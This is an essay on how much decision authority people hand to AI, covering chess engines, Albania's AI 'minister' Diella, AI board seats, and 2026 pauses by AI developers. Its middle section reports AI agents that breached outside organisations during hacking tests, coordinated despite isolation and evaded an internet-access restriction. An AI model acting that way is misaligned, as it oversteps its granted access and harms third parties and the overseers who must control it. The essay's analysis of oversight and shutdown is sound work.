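FIDE, the international chess federation, nevertheless gives titles only to humans. A player who consults a program during a game is cheating, however good its advice. People recognise the program's ability, but they want to know which human plays best.

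Chess programs still have a lot of influence. Grandmasters use them to prepare, and commentators use them to judge who is winning. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, the main international federation allows players to use them during games. The programs do most of the analysis, although humans hold the titles. Nearly all games between top correspondence players end in draws.

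That federation lets a player claim a win or a draw when only a few pieces are left and a database of solved positions shows the result. The database has something close to formal authority because its answers are provably correct, and few questions outside mathematics and games can be settled so completely.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a virtual minister. According to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025), Diella would decide all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Digital Times Nigeria reported that it would take over these decisions step by step.

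Diella had no formal authority to make decisions. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not include Diella, and that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reported the presidency's explanation that this role was one of the prime minister's functions. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions. It was still answering simple questions on a government website.

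By February 2026, the government had scaled back its promise. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quoted Rama as saying that the government was not giving Diella responsibility for final decisions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Meanwhile, prosecutors investigating allegations that included tender-rigging had put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest. The charges did not show that anyone had tampered with Diella, but they did show why it matters who controls a supposedly incorruptible machine. The people who choose its data and settings may have relatives to favour, even though Diella, as it said in a speech to parliament, has none.

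Rama presented a new procurement system in November 2026, on the 17th according to Abc News' *Modeli i ri i prokurimeve publike*. The government said in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology would support every step but humans would still make the decisions. Work on the system was only about to start. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that a second AI system, Gjoni, would join Diella, and that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually.

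Fourteen months after the announcement, there was still no record of whether Diella judged tenders better than officials did. In a video message reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella claimed to have helped issue more than 160,000 documents to citizens and called procurement a new task. As evidence that procurement had improved, Rama said that direct negotiations without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the previous year. But nearly all of that period came before Diella existed.

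Diella could still gain real authority. Rama told the November audience that it would oversee how officials wrote technical requirements, calculated spending limits and evaluated bids. A requirement that bidders have ten years' experience, for example, would exclude every new company before an official compared any offers, and a human signature at the end would do little for those companies. Rama also still seems to want AI to handle public procurement entirely. *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, published by 24 Orë a week earlier, reported that aim in a headline.

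### Seats in Kazakhstan and the Emirates

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. One vote rarely decides anything, though this sounds like more authority than Diella has. On a board of eight humans and one AI, the AI's vote matters only when the humans split four against four. If each human tossed a coin, that would happen in 27 percent of votes. If each had a 90 percent chance of supporting the management, it would happen in fewer than one vote in 200.

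In June 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions and give technical advice but, unlike SKAI, would not vote. It might still have more influence, because an adviser whose analysis everyone reads can change several votes at once.

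Neither announcement shows how much either system has affected decisions, and the systems' titles are weak evidence of it. To find out, the fund or the cabinet would have to record what its human members intended to do before they saw the AI's analysis, and compare this with what they then did.

### Taking authority back

AI companies took some authority back from their own systems in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. For two weeks after the break-in, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training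 run on hold until 28 August.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The company stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI acted again in September, stopping a training run after the agent being trained got around a restriction on its internet access. It also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

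These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for companies to stop, because two of the leading developers paused when no court or regulator had ordered them to. But the companies were unusually well placed to act. They controlled the computers, they could stop a training run without closing a hospital or a bank, and the incidents were public and embarrassing.

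Being able to shut down an AI system is much less useful if its owner doesn't know when to do it, and in these cases noticing the problem took longer than stopping it. On 20 July, OpenAI found out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than three months after the earliest tests.

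The general trend continued despite the pauses. Anthropic announced the new default for Claude Code eight days after disclosing the breaches. The two decisions may be consistent, since a checker that catches more dangerous commands could be a sensible response to agents that go too far. But the timing shows that a company can reduce AI's authority in its own laboratory while its customers are giving AI more.

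### What the cases predict

If better judgement were enough to bring authority, chess programs would have the most. The cases fit better with a different explanation, which is that authority moves fastest when the people who benefit can grant it without asking anyone else:

| Task | Who can hand over the decision | Who suffers most from a mistake | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | The user, or the agent's maker by default | Usually the user's own organisation | Automated checking after about 18 months |
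| Driving a taxi | State regulators | Passengers and other road users | Driverless rides after about 11 years |
| Reading a breast scan | Health services and regulators | Patients | Fewer readers, but still at least one |
| Awarding a tender | The government | Bidders and taxpayers | Officials still decide |

If this explanation is right, companies will hand bookkeeping and customer service to machines next, because they can do so without a new law and can correct most mistakes with an apology or a refund. Courts and armies would be slower to delegate, although a war could change that for armies. The explanation also implies that people will give up decisions about how to do something before decisions about what to do.

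But this evidence is narrow. In Anthropic's February study, nearly half of the actions by agents on the company's public platform were in software development, and only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Programmers are also unusually good at testing a machine's work. If accountants and lawyers give agents authority just as quickly, even when nobody can easily check the results, then the table overstates how careful people are.

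It would be useful to track how people divide planning and execution with AI systems. People made about 70 percent of planning decisions in Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. If that share stays about the same through several generations of better models, people probably want to keep control of their aims. If it falls steadily among users with the same experience doing the same kinds of work, they may have kept control only because they didn't yet trust the machines.

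Albania could test its claim that humans will still make the decisions. Each year, auditors could secretly add some fake tenders with obvious faults to the new system, much as Anthropic showed its testers dangerous commands. If officials noticed when Diella recommended the wrong bidder, they would still have real authority. If they signed almost everything, the government would have given Diella most of the power that Rama first announced, whatever the law said.

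People can test whether they could take authority back from machines without waiting for an accident. A company could switch off its AI agents for one day every three months and measure how much of its normal work it could still do. Suppose it managed 80 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the third and 10 percent in the fifth. The company could still switch the agents off in the fifth year, but it could hardly function without them.
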